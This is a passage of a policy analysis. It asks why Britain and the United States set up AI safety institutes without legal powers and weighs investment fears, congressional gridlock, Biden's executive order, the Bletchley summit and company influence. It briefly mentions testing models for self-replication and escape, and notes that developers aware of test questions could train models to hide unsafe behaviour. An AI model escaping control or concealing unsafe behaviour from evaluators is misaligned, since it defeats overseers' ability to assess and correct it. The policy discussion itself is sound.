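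Global enthusiasm for AI also makes it hard to measure how a country's rules affect investment. By late 2025 AI was attracting nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). With that much money available, AI funding could rise in a country even while its rules were deterring some investment.

Britain is also an imperfect example of a country without AI rules. From July 2024 its government was promising a law on frontier models, so investors had to allow for one. British companies that sell AI in the EU must obey the AI Act. In the one direct comparison Tomić and Dragičević offer, AI patents grew by 51% in Britain and 87% in the EU. These figures mostly cover years when neither place had an AI law in force, so they are weak evidence against the British strategy.

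### The case that rules attract investment

Ministers acknowledged in the white paper that clear and consistent regulation can support business investment, and that companies had complained about uncertainty because AI had no common rules. They credited Britain's success in AI partly to its reputation for high-quality regulators. Industry had also warned them that a disproportionate number of small businesses might leave the market if regulators' demands were incoherent. A single clear law could have been one answer to that problem.

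The white paper's non-statutory principles left much of the uncertainty in place, because a company still could not be sure how each regulator would apply them.

Businesses were divided when Sunak spoke in October. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* contrasted his speech with companies' wish for clarity, but the surveys it cited mainly measured worry. One found that 99% of European business and IT professionals feared that attackers would exploit AI, which they could fear without wanting a new regulator. Amanda Brock, who runs the open-source technology group OpenUK, told ITPro that Sunak was right not to rush.

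The CBI (2023), one of Britain's main business lobbies, also welcomed his promise not to rush. But its technology director, Benjamin Reid, wanted "immediate effective governance" of the AI that businesses were already using. He asked ministers to implement the white paper as vigorously as they were pursuing the summit, but did not ask for a new law.

A stronger objection to the British strategy is that the EU's AI Act, as Burges Salmon pointed out, covers systems on the EU market wherever their makers are based. A British start-up that sells diagnostic software to German hospitals must meet EU requirements, however light the rules are at home. It could save money on sales in Britain, but only by running two versions of its product or two sets of procedures.

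*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) suggests that many international companies may prefer to follow the EU's rules everywhere. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect", and Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) counts it among Europe's main strengths in digital policy. If it works for AI, Britain gives up influence over the rules by not regulating, without sparing its exporters much regulation.

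The EU's experience also shows that passing a law does not immediately create certainty. In 2025, 50 European business leaders asked for parts of the AI Act to be postponed, complaining of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulations, Out-Law News reported. The code of practice meant to explain the duties on general-purpose models was late. Until officials settle such details, investors face the cost of a law without the certainty it was meant to provide.

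### Threats to leave

The best-known threat came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 May 2023, eight days after he had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. He told reporters in London, speaking of the requirements in the EU's draft AI law, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". His main objection was that the draft might classify models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety duties. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he also said there were "technical limits to what's possible".

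After Altman threatened to leave Europe, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton said that Europe's rules were not up for bargaining. Two days after the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) also quotes him as saying he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back", so he evidently thought the text could still change.

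Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used internal EU documents to show that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating its general-purpose systems as high risk under the AI Act. Microsoft and Google wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put AI to risky uses rather than on those that built the general models. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high risk, and it gave foundation models a shorter list of duties. The documents show that OpenAI was negotiating the terms on which it would stay in the EU, though they don't prove that its lobbying caused the change.

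Altman's remark was probably both a bargaining move and an honest warning that OpenAI might be unable to obey the law. But The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) was surely right that OpenAI did not intend to leave more than 500 million customers to Google.

Italy provided a small test of this fear in spring 2023. After its data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT used personal data, OpenAI blocked the service there at the end of March, made changes, and restored it about four weeks later.

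Altman was also talking about where OpenAI would sell its products. He did not threaten to move researchers or data centres out of the EU, so even a sincere threat would have been weak evidence that regulation drives investment away.

In June, European executives warned EU institutions in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the Parliament's draft could lead innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw their capital. More than 160 people signed it, including executives from Siemens, Airbus and Renault and the founders of Mistral AI, a new French developer of language models. Mistral might have been able to build its models elsewhere. But many of the other signatories ran businesses that could not easily move, such as the supermarket chain Carrefour, and were more worried about the price and supply of AI than about their own location.

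The executives objected to a detailed statute, but they still wanted a regulator. They asked for a law confined to broad principles, with "a dedicated regulatory body composed of experts at EU level" to apply them, and they listed safety testing before release among the "requirements that must be enforced". The regulator they proposed would have had far more authority than Britain gave UK AISI four months later.

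Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading work on the law, said he was convinced the signatories had not read the text, which he thought already contained their concrete suggestions. Digital Europe, a trade association whose members include SAP and Ericsson, had called the draft "a text we can work with", according to Toh in *'Serious concerns': Top companies raise alarm over Europe's proposed AI law*. France, Germany and Italy took the executives' worries more seriously that autumn.

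Companies' decisions about where to open offices are more informative than their warnings, because offices cost money. In June 2023 OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the United States. Ministers could reasonably call that a success, and the white paper may have helped. But London also had Google DeepMind, strong universities and many AI researchers, and OpenAI stressed the chance to recruit talent. In September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin, while the EU was still negotiating the law that Altman had said might force the company to leave the EU.

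Apple and Meta later showed that companies will withhold products. In the summer of 2024, Apple held back AI features from the EU and Meta said it would not offer its coming multimodal models there, according to reports that Tomić and Dragičević cite. These decisions hurt European users, but both companies announced them before the AI Act took effect, so other EU rules probably mattered more. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld more models in the EU than in Britain, but the difference was only four percentage points, and regulation may not explain all of it.

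### Why Britain had more to fear than Brussels

Britain lacked the EU's bargaining power. It has less than a sixth of the EU's population, and a company unwilling to give up the European market might be willing to make British customers wait. Ministers therefore had a good reason to avoid strict rules that applied only in Britain.

The fear of driving away investment hardly applies to a duty on frontier developers to share test results and report serious incidents. By late 2023, those developers could expect to have to give the EU similar information. Once they had prepared it, sending it to the British government as well would have taken little extra work, and they would have lost customers by leaving Britain.

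A British licence for training frontier models would have been riskier. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, but if Britain had refused a licence or taken months to decide, its American parent could have trained the model in the United States without moving any researchers. Britain would then have lost the data centre investment, and its regulator would have had no control over the training.

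## Legislative gridlock in the United States, and what a president could create alone

In the United States, only Congress can create an AI regulator, and in 2023 Congress was deeply divided, an obstacle Sunak's government did not face. President Biden's administration could, however, open a new office inside an existing department within days. On this explanation, the United States got a testing institute because the White House could set one up without a vote in Congress.

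### What needs an act of Congress

A British prime minister usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can expect to pass most of the government's bills, but an American president often cannot. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass the same text before the president can sign it. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority prevent a final vote. In 2023 Republicans narrowly controlled the House and Democrats narrowly controlled the Senate, so neither party could pass a law alone.

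A new regulator needs legal authority, which only Congress can grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a legal guide for members of Congress, quotes a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that federal agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided". A regulator also needs money, which the Constitution forbids agencies to spend without an appropriation, and someone to run it. According to *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2018), also from the Research Service, the executive branch itself accepts that a president generally cannot create a new federal office headed by a principal officer, meaning someone who has significant authority and reports directly to the president.

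The rules for an office inside an existing department are much looser. A "housekeeping statute" lets department heads make rules for running their own departments, and other laws let them delegate tasks to their staff. In 1977 the secretary of health, education and welfare used these powers to set up an Office of Human Development Services, and the government's chief auditor found this lawful.

Such an office can even make binding decisions. The secretary of labor created an Administrative Review Board that no statute mentioned and let it issue final rulings in whistleblower cases. The Congressional Research Service notes that a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement because the law already allowed the secretary to delegate that authority.

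Biden could create an office without Congress, and it could use whatever powers its department already had. But no department had a general power to license AI models or order one off the market.

### The proposals for a licensing agency

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms. Sam Altman of OpenAI first proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could withdraw a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He also called for safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and for independent experts to audit the results.

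His written evidence was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government "consider" licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold. Registration could mean little more than notifying the government, and the written text did not ask for a new agency.

Support for an agency came from both parties. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any company released a model to 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall a model after its release.

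When Graham asked Christina Montgomery of IBM whether the country needed an agency to regulate AI, she answered, "I don't think so." She wanted regulators to control particular uses of AI, and said existing regulators had been clear that they could do so in their own fields. The British white paper had made a very similar argument. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed.

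The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law on 8 September. It would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might help enforce the law.

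The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue. They would clarify that Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Several senators at the May hearing regretted giving social media companies that protection when the industry was young.

By the four-power test, the oversight body would have been a full regulator. It could have refused to license a developer that had not tested its model. But the framework did not define a "sophisticated" model, specify the tests one had to pass or set a deadline for the body's decisions. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy (2023).

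Congress also had proposals for other agencies. Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, listed a bill by Graham and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren to license dominant online platforms, and another to create a commission for digital platforms. A third would only have set up a bipartisan commission to study what kind of AI oversight the country needed. Lenhart called the overall approach "scattered".

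### Why Congress did not act

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and three other senators, two of them Republicans, held nine private "AI Insight Forums". Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. When Schumer asked at the first forum, on 13 September, whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

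They did not agree on what that role should be. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reports that opinions differed on the Blumenthal–Hawley agency and that Schumer said "no consensus emerged yet" on licensing, testing or other methods. Hawley called that forum a "giant cocktail party" for Big Tech and refused to attend.

The guests also disagreed about the danger. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked 17 experts and executives to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and several said zero. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, complained that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the answer (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). People who saw no risk had little reason to accept a licensing system built to control it.

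After the last forum, on 6 December, the hosts handed the work to the committees that Schumer had set out to bypass. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Todd Young, one of the Republican hosts, confirmed in January 2024 that the Senate would pursue several smaller bills instead of one major law. In May the four senators published a roadmap that proposed large sums for AI research but no licensing agency. Mike Rounds, the other Republican host, defended the spending as a way to compete with other countries and perhaps help cure some cancers, according to DRG News (2024).

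The House was a bigger obstacle. Its Republican speaker, Kevin McCarthy, largely controlled which bills came to a vote. In September, Grisales (2023) reported in *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress* that McCarthy opposed a new AI agency. At the time, Congress had 16 days to prevent a government shutdown, and McCarthy had just moved forward with an impeachment inquiry against Biden.

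On 3 October the House removed McCarthy as speaker, and it had no elected replacement for three weeks. Don Beyer, the leading Democrat in Congress's AI caucus, said everything had "slowed down to stop". But the bills he hoped to pass that year were modest. One would have given researchers better data, and he called it "not so much regulation", according to MeriTalk's *House Tussles Slowing Down AI Work, AI Caucus Leader Says*. Another would have applied NIST's voluntary risk framework to government contracts.

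The leadership crisis therefore does little to explain why Congress didn't create an AI regulator. The House lost three weeks in October, but the Blumenthal–Hawley plan was still only a framework then, and the speaker the House had just removed opposed the idea. The crisis did make it nearly impossible for Congress to pass any AI law before the Bletchley summit.

Licensing also had critics outside Congress. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the Washington Examiner that start-ups might not have the time or money for the legal process. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* questioned whether America needed another agency when it already had so many. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reports that Lenhart welcomed the senators' framework but doubted that one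 body could have enough expertise to oversee everything from self-driving cars to housing.

Lenhart's objection applied to only part of the framework, which covered both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses such as facial recognition. An agency for the few companies training models like GPT-4 would not have needed expertise in housing. A narrower proposal might have had a better chance, though McCarthy opposed any new AI agency.

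### Reports under a Cold War law

On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies. An executive order cannot create new legal powers, but it can direct officials to use powers Congress has already granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government secure what it needs for national defence.

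Using that act, the order told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping someone make a weapon. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the work from sophisticated attackers;
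- who owned and held the model weights, the trained parameters that someone would need to steal to copy a model, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of safety tests in which people try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until the commerce secretary set other technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Twenty thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could do that many in about two months at full speed, though chips in real training runs work well below full speed. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower.

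Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, enough to reach the model threshold in less than 12 days. Under a separate emergency law, the order required the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

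These duties gave the government the first of a regulator's four powers, the power to compel information. American policy was therefore partly compulsory in November 2023, even though US AISI was voluntary. According to *Certified Safe*, no existing model was above the threshold as late as August 2024, but the order also required companies to report plans to train one that would be. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel leading developers to report. It did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned from them.

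The order was much weaker on testing. Until NIST wrote guidance, a company had to report the results of "any" relevant tests it had run, on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had run none had nothing to report. The order did not require developers to let government testers examine their models, and it did not let the government stop a release.

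The legal basis for Biden's order was also open to attack. The Mercatus Center pointed out that the testing and reporting requirements relied on a Cold War law about national defence. The order justified them as a way to ensure reliable AI for defence and critical infrastructure. That argument is reasonable for a model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software, but harder to defend for a general duty to report on every very large model.

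### Why the institute had no powers of its own

The commerce secretary announced US AISI two days after Biden signed the order. She put it in NIST, which Congress had told in 2020 to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The institute could build on that work without new legislation, but like NIST, it had no power over AI companies.

The White House gave US AISI a broad technical mandate. The institute would turn NIST's risk framework into practical guidelines, tools and benchmarks, and test models for dangerous capabilities. It would also write technical guidance on subjects such as watermarking, transparency and algorithmic discrimination for "regulators considering rulemaking and enforcement". The administration thus expected other agencies to turn some of the institute's work into binding rules.

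Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, said the agency was responsible for "helping industry understand how to manage the risks" of AI products. Companies, universities and civil society groups could join a consortium and contribute expertise, models, data or equipment (NIST, 2023). A regulator would be wary of working this way, because it might later have to punish its partners.

Even this office needed money from Congress. In March 2024 lawmakers let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, less than a tenth of the £100 million Britain had launched its taskforce with. That August the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release.

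The order connected the voluntary and compulsory parts of American policy. NIST was to write guidelines for safety testing within 270 days, and companies would then use those guidelines to report their results. Scientists with no legal powers could therefore have influenced what companies were legally required to tell the Department of Commerce. The order was similar to the disclosure bill that Britain could have passed, but the order did not give the testers a right to examine models.

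### How much gridlock explains

Gridlock convincingly explains why the United States did not create a licensing agency in 2023. Creating one would have required votes from many House Republicans, whose leader opposed the idea, and from at least nine Republican senators. Even senators who wanted to regulate AI did not agree on licensing. Biden could not have changed this in the few months between the Altman hearing and the Bletchley summit.

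The administration must have had some reason besides gridlock to choose a testing institute, such as the lack of expertise that British ministers also described. Without Congress, Biden could still have relied on the reporting duty alone, asked existing regulators to do more, or paid universities to study the models. He could also have put the testers in the Department of Energy, which has long experience with secret weapons research. The order told that department to build tools for testing whether AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

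Gridlock in Congress also does not explain why the institute was kept separate from the compulsory reporting. The commerce secretary was in charge of both and could have given the reporting work to an office that also employed the testers, much as the labor secretary gave his board the power to decide cases. Instead, the Department of Commerce chose its Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, to collect the reports. This kept NIST out of enforcement, which may have helped it work with companies.

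It is also doubtful that Biden wanted a licensing agency. When he launched the order, he called on Congress to pass a data privacy law but did not ask for an AI licensing agency. This is weak evidence, because a president might stay quiet about a proposal that was certain to fail. But the claim that Congress prevented Biden from creating a regulator needs evidence that he tried to create one, or at least wanted to.

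A united Congress might well have chosen voluntary standards too. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, had planned a bill to license advanced models, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*. But the bill they introduced with two colleagues in April 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law and had it develop voluntary standards. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill that September. Both bills had bipartisan support, and neither would have created a licensing system.

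Both bills cleared their committees, but they also failed to become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. This supports the gridlock explanation, because Congress could not pass even a modest law that many members of both parties backed. It also means that nobody can cleanly separate gridlock from a preference for voluntary standards, since most members may have preferred such standards and Congress was still too slow to pass them.

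From January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so the split between the parties explained inaction less well than before, although the Senate's 60-vote rule remained. Ted Cruz, the new chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called for a "light" touch and introduced a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, had also changed his position. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake", Fortune (2025) reported.

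Ending divided government was not enough to produce a regulator. But these Republicans did not share Biden's views, so their choices are not evidence of what a Democratic Congress would have done in 2023. Some members of Congress still wanted a regulator. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy that developers of advanced models would have to join before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Their proposal combined a testing body with legal powers, an option that most of the 2023 debate had overlooked.

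### The comparison with Britain

Britain also needed an act of Parliament to give a public body new powers over AI companies. But the Conservatives had won a majority of 80 in the House of Commons in 2019, and Sunak's government still had a comfortable one in 2023. It controlled most of the parliamentary timetable, and the House of Lords could normally delay a bill for only about a year. Ministers could have introduced a short bill on frontier models in November and expected it to pass.

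Britain's Conservative government had a large majority in 2023 but chose not to legislate on frontier AI. Labour won an even larger majority in 2024 and, despite promising binding rules, did not introduce a frontier AI bill in its first two years. British governments are sometimes short of parliamentary time, but they decide which bills to put first.

Gridlock therefore cannot be the reason both countries built institutes without powers. It may still explain the American choice, since two governments can adopt the same policy for different reasons. But both governments had expressed worries about safety, innovation and their own lack of expertise, and Britain had no gridlock. It is at least plausible that the United States would have made the same choice without gridlock too.

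Biden faced a hostile House, but he used an old law, the Defense Production Act, to demand information from frontier developers. Britain had no close equivalent ready to use, but Sunak had a majority and could have passed a reporting duty far more easily than Biden could. Instead, he announced an institute that had to ask developers for the information.

### What a later president could undo

A president can revoke an executive order at any time. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in Counsel Stack's copy of the federal code. Three days later he ordered his advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). The reporting requirement had no other basis. The Department of Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports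 quarterly, but had not completed it when Biden left office.

A statute would have protected the policy better, though not completely. In 1973 President Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that Congress had created. A federal court stopped him, ruling that he could not close it without Congress's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president can still neglect an agency or appoint a leader who dislikes its work. But Trump would have needed Congress to repeal the law to take away a licensing agency's legal powers, and gridlock would have helped keep the regulator in place.

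US AISI survived the repeal of Biden's order because the Department of Commerce, rather than the order itself, had created it. The department had set it up to carry out the work the order gave NIST. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

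The new center kept much of the old institute's technical work. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with companies and to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. That September, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

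British ministers changed UK AISI's name and focus in the same year, also without legislation, though gridlock played no part there. An institute that exists only by executive decision is easy to redirect, whether or not the legislature can pass a law. This flexibility may also have helped US AISI survive, because Lutnick could adapt it to the new administration's priorities instead of closing it.

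### Voluntary promises and a request for new powers

In late 2026 the main federal arrangement for frontier AI was again a set of promises. On 29 September Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order of the same day that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

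The accord may still change what companies do. A president has many ways to help or hurt an AI company, and few companies would want to break a public promise to him. The White House had already shown its influence that autumn, when it asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company can decline to hire an auditor without breaking the law. The accord also gives CAISI no legal right to examine a model, and a later president could abandon the accord as easily as Trump abandoned Biden's order.

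Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposed a general pause, but under his proposal a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

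The power to block training would let the government act earlier than a power to stop a release, and it could also cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. In this respect Amodei's proposal resembles the licensing system that Altman had described to the Senate three and a half years before, and it would face many of the same obstacles in Congress. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. If Congress passed such a law, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

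## The summit deadline, company influence and imitation as further explanations

Gridlock may explain why the United States did not create a regulator, but it cannot explain why Britain didn't. Governments may also have had reasons they were less willing to publicize. Britain needed something to announce at its own summit, the companies that controlled the models may have preferred tests to enforcement, and governments that set up institutes later may have copied the first two.

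### The Bletchley deadline

ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that Sunak announced plans for the summit in June 2023. It opened on 1 November, less than five months later. Donelan put the average time to pass a law at about a year, so Sunak could not have set up a regulator in time. An institute was much easier because the staff were already in place. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported the day after the summit that the new body would continue the taskforce's safety research and evaluations.

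The government also had few other achievements it could count on. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Gill wrote that officials had arranged the summit quickly and that key guests confirmed very late. Two weeks earlier, he thought, the final announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". Most of them, including an agreement on testing, an international advisory panel and a series of future summits, depended on other governments, but Britain could create the institute by itself. Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023) called the two countries' plans for institutes the summit's most concrete result.

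The summit deadline probably explains why Britain launched its institute that week and built it out of the taskforce. It explains the lack of a regulator less well, because ministers had already ruled out a new one in March, before Sunak announced the summit. That explanation would be stronger if a memo or a former official showed that ministers had considered a regulator and dropped it because it could not be ready in time.

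Sunak also did not need a finished regulator to make an announcement. He could have promised a bill at Bletchley and included it in the King's Speech five days after the summit ended. But Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Camrose, the AI minister, said the government planned no AI legislation in the coming session.

The summit seems to have had even less effect on the American decision. A British official told Bloomberg that the United States had disclosed its plans for an institute months earlier and had timed the announcement for the summit. The official had a motive to say so, because commentators were suggesting that Washington had upstaged Sunak. If the account is true, the summit determined only when the Americans announced their institute.

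### Company influence on the decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the models that Britain wanted to test. They had little to lose by agreeing to tests, while a regulator might one day have blocked their products. The public evidence that they influenced the decision consists of meetings, negotiations over access and links between staff and companies. The best evidence would be a record of a company asking ministers for an institute instead of a regulator, followed by a change in the government's plans.

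In May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting. Sunak told the newspaper that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, in which Sunak was the one pressing for tests. After discussing the economy, he surprised the visiting executives by asking about AI's risks, and he got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release. The taskforce was already a month old, so the executives did not give him the idea of a government AI team at that meeting, though they may have strengthened his interest in testing.

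Donelan met Google DeepMind alone on 24 August and Anthropic alone on 29 August, according to the ministerial meeting logs of Britain's technology department, DSIT. Also on 29 August, she met eight other organisations together at one roundtable, including the Trades Union Congress, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In June, Camrose had held separate AI roundtables for companies, academics and civil society groups, according to DSIT's log for the previous quarter.

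The logs show who had access to ministers, but not what anyone asked for. They list the purpose of Donelan's meetings with the two developers only as "Meeting on AI". Any government planning to test those companies' models would have needed to talk to them, whether or not it also planned to regulate them.

Critics also pointed to personal and financial ties:

- Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, according to The New York Times. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion when the newspaper interviewed him in May 2026, so the sale cost him a great deal.
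- Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. The department did not reply when Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company.
- One of Sunak's advisers was on leave from Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs start-ups. Its investors included two of DeepMind's founders, according to The Citizens (2023), a campaign group.

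Washington had similar links. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to leading AI companies, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote that this network pushed policymakers to focus on AI's long-term dangers, and that this focus could crowd out other concerns and benefit the top companies.

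These ties may help explain why both governments paid so much attention to catastrophic risks from frontier models. They are much less useful for explaining why the institutes had no legal powers, because someone who believes that AI could cause human extinction has a strong reason to want a regulator.

Some company leaders publicly asked for a regulator. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Some technology executives also signed the statement on extinction risk that Sunak later quoted. The statement did not ask for a regulator, but signing it would have been an unlikely choice for executives trying to persuade governments that tests would be enough.

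Companies that publicly ask for regulation may still lobby against it in private. EU documents showed that OpenAI had argued in Brussels for lighter duties on its general-purpose systems. A licensing system might have suited the largest developers by keeping out smaller ones. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, told Sifted that alarm about extreme risks could hand the future to a few large companies. Critics could therefore blame company influence for either weak rules or strong ones, so the explanation is hard to test without knowing what the companies asked British ministers to do.

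Elon Musk's view was the closest to what Britain did. At the summit, he supported an "independent referee" that could watch the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm", but he warned governments against rushing into regulation. Sunak had already announced the institute by then, so Musk's remark shows that the design suited at least one AI executive, but not that he influenced it.

British ministers had also made much the same case against a new AI regulator in 2018, well before these contacts. The companies may have helped keep the policy in place after ChatGPT, when ministers had good reason to reconsider it. But the public evidence does not show that ministers would otherwise have created a regulator.

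### Dependence on the companies

The companies had a clearer influence on how the testing would work. Sunak told a London technology conference in June that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details.

British officials then asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed a deeper examination than typing questions into a chat interface. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then demand the same. The officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake.

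The two sides also had to prevent the companies from watching the tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide unsafe behaviour. They agreed that the companies would keep no logs and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives expert help with that can probably give it with a dangerous one.

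The dispute over weights began after ministers had ruled out a regulator but before they published the institute's founding document in November, so it may have influenced the institute's terms of access. TIME reports that officials much preferred keeping the companies friendly to risking the loss of the models. An official who held that view in the summer is unlikely to have wanted to threaten the same companies with fines in the autumn.

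But the government depended on the companies partly because it had no legal right to examine their models. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that it was hard to avoid such a relationship "in a purely voluntary regime". This dependence resulted at least partly from the decision not to regulate, so it can't be the original reason for that decision.

Company influence may help explain why the decision lasted. Araujo and colleagues reported a concern that voluntary cooperation through the institutes could make governments less willing to regulate effectively. Britain's ties to the companies also grew beyond testing. When ministers renamed UK AISI in February 2025, they also announced plans to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services (Fortune, 2025). Ministers who hope for Anthropic's help have another reason not to antagonise it, though nobody has shown that this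 delayed Labour's bill.

### How Japan followed

Sifted reported on the first day of the summit that British officials would spend the next day trying to persuade other governments to set up institutes like Britain's. But Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, preferred to pool research in something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments.

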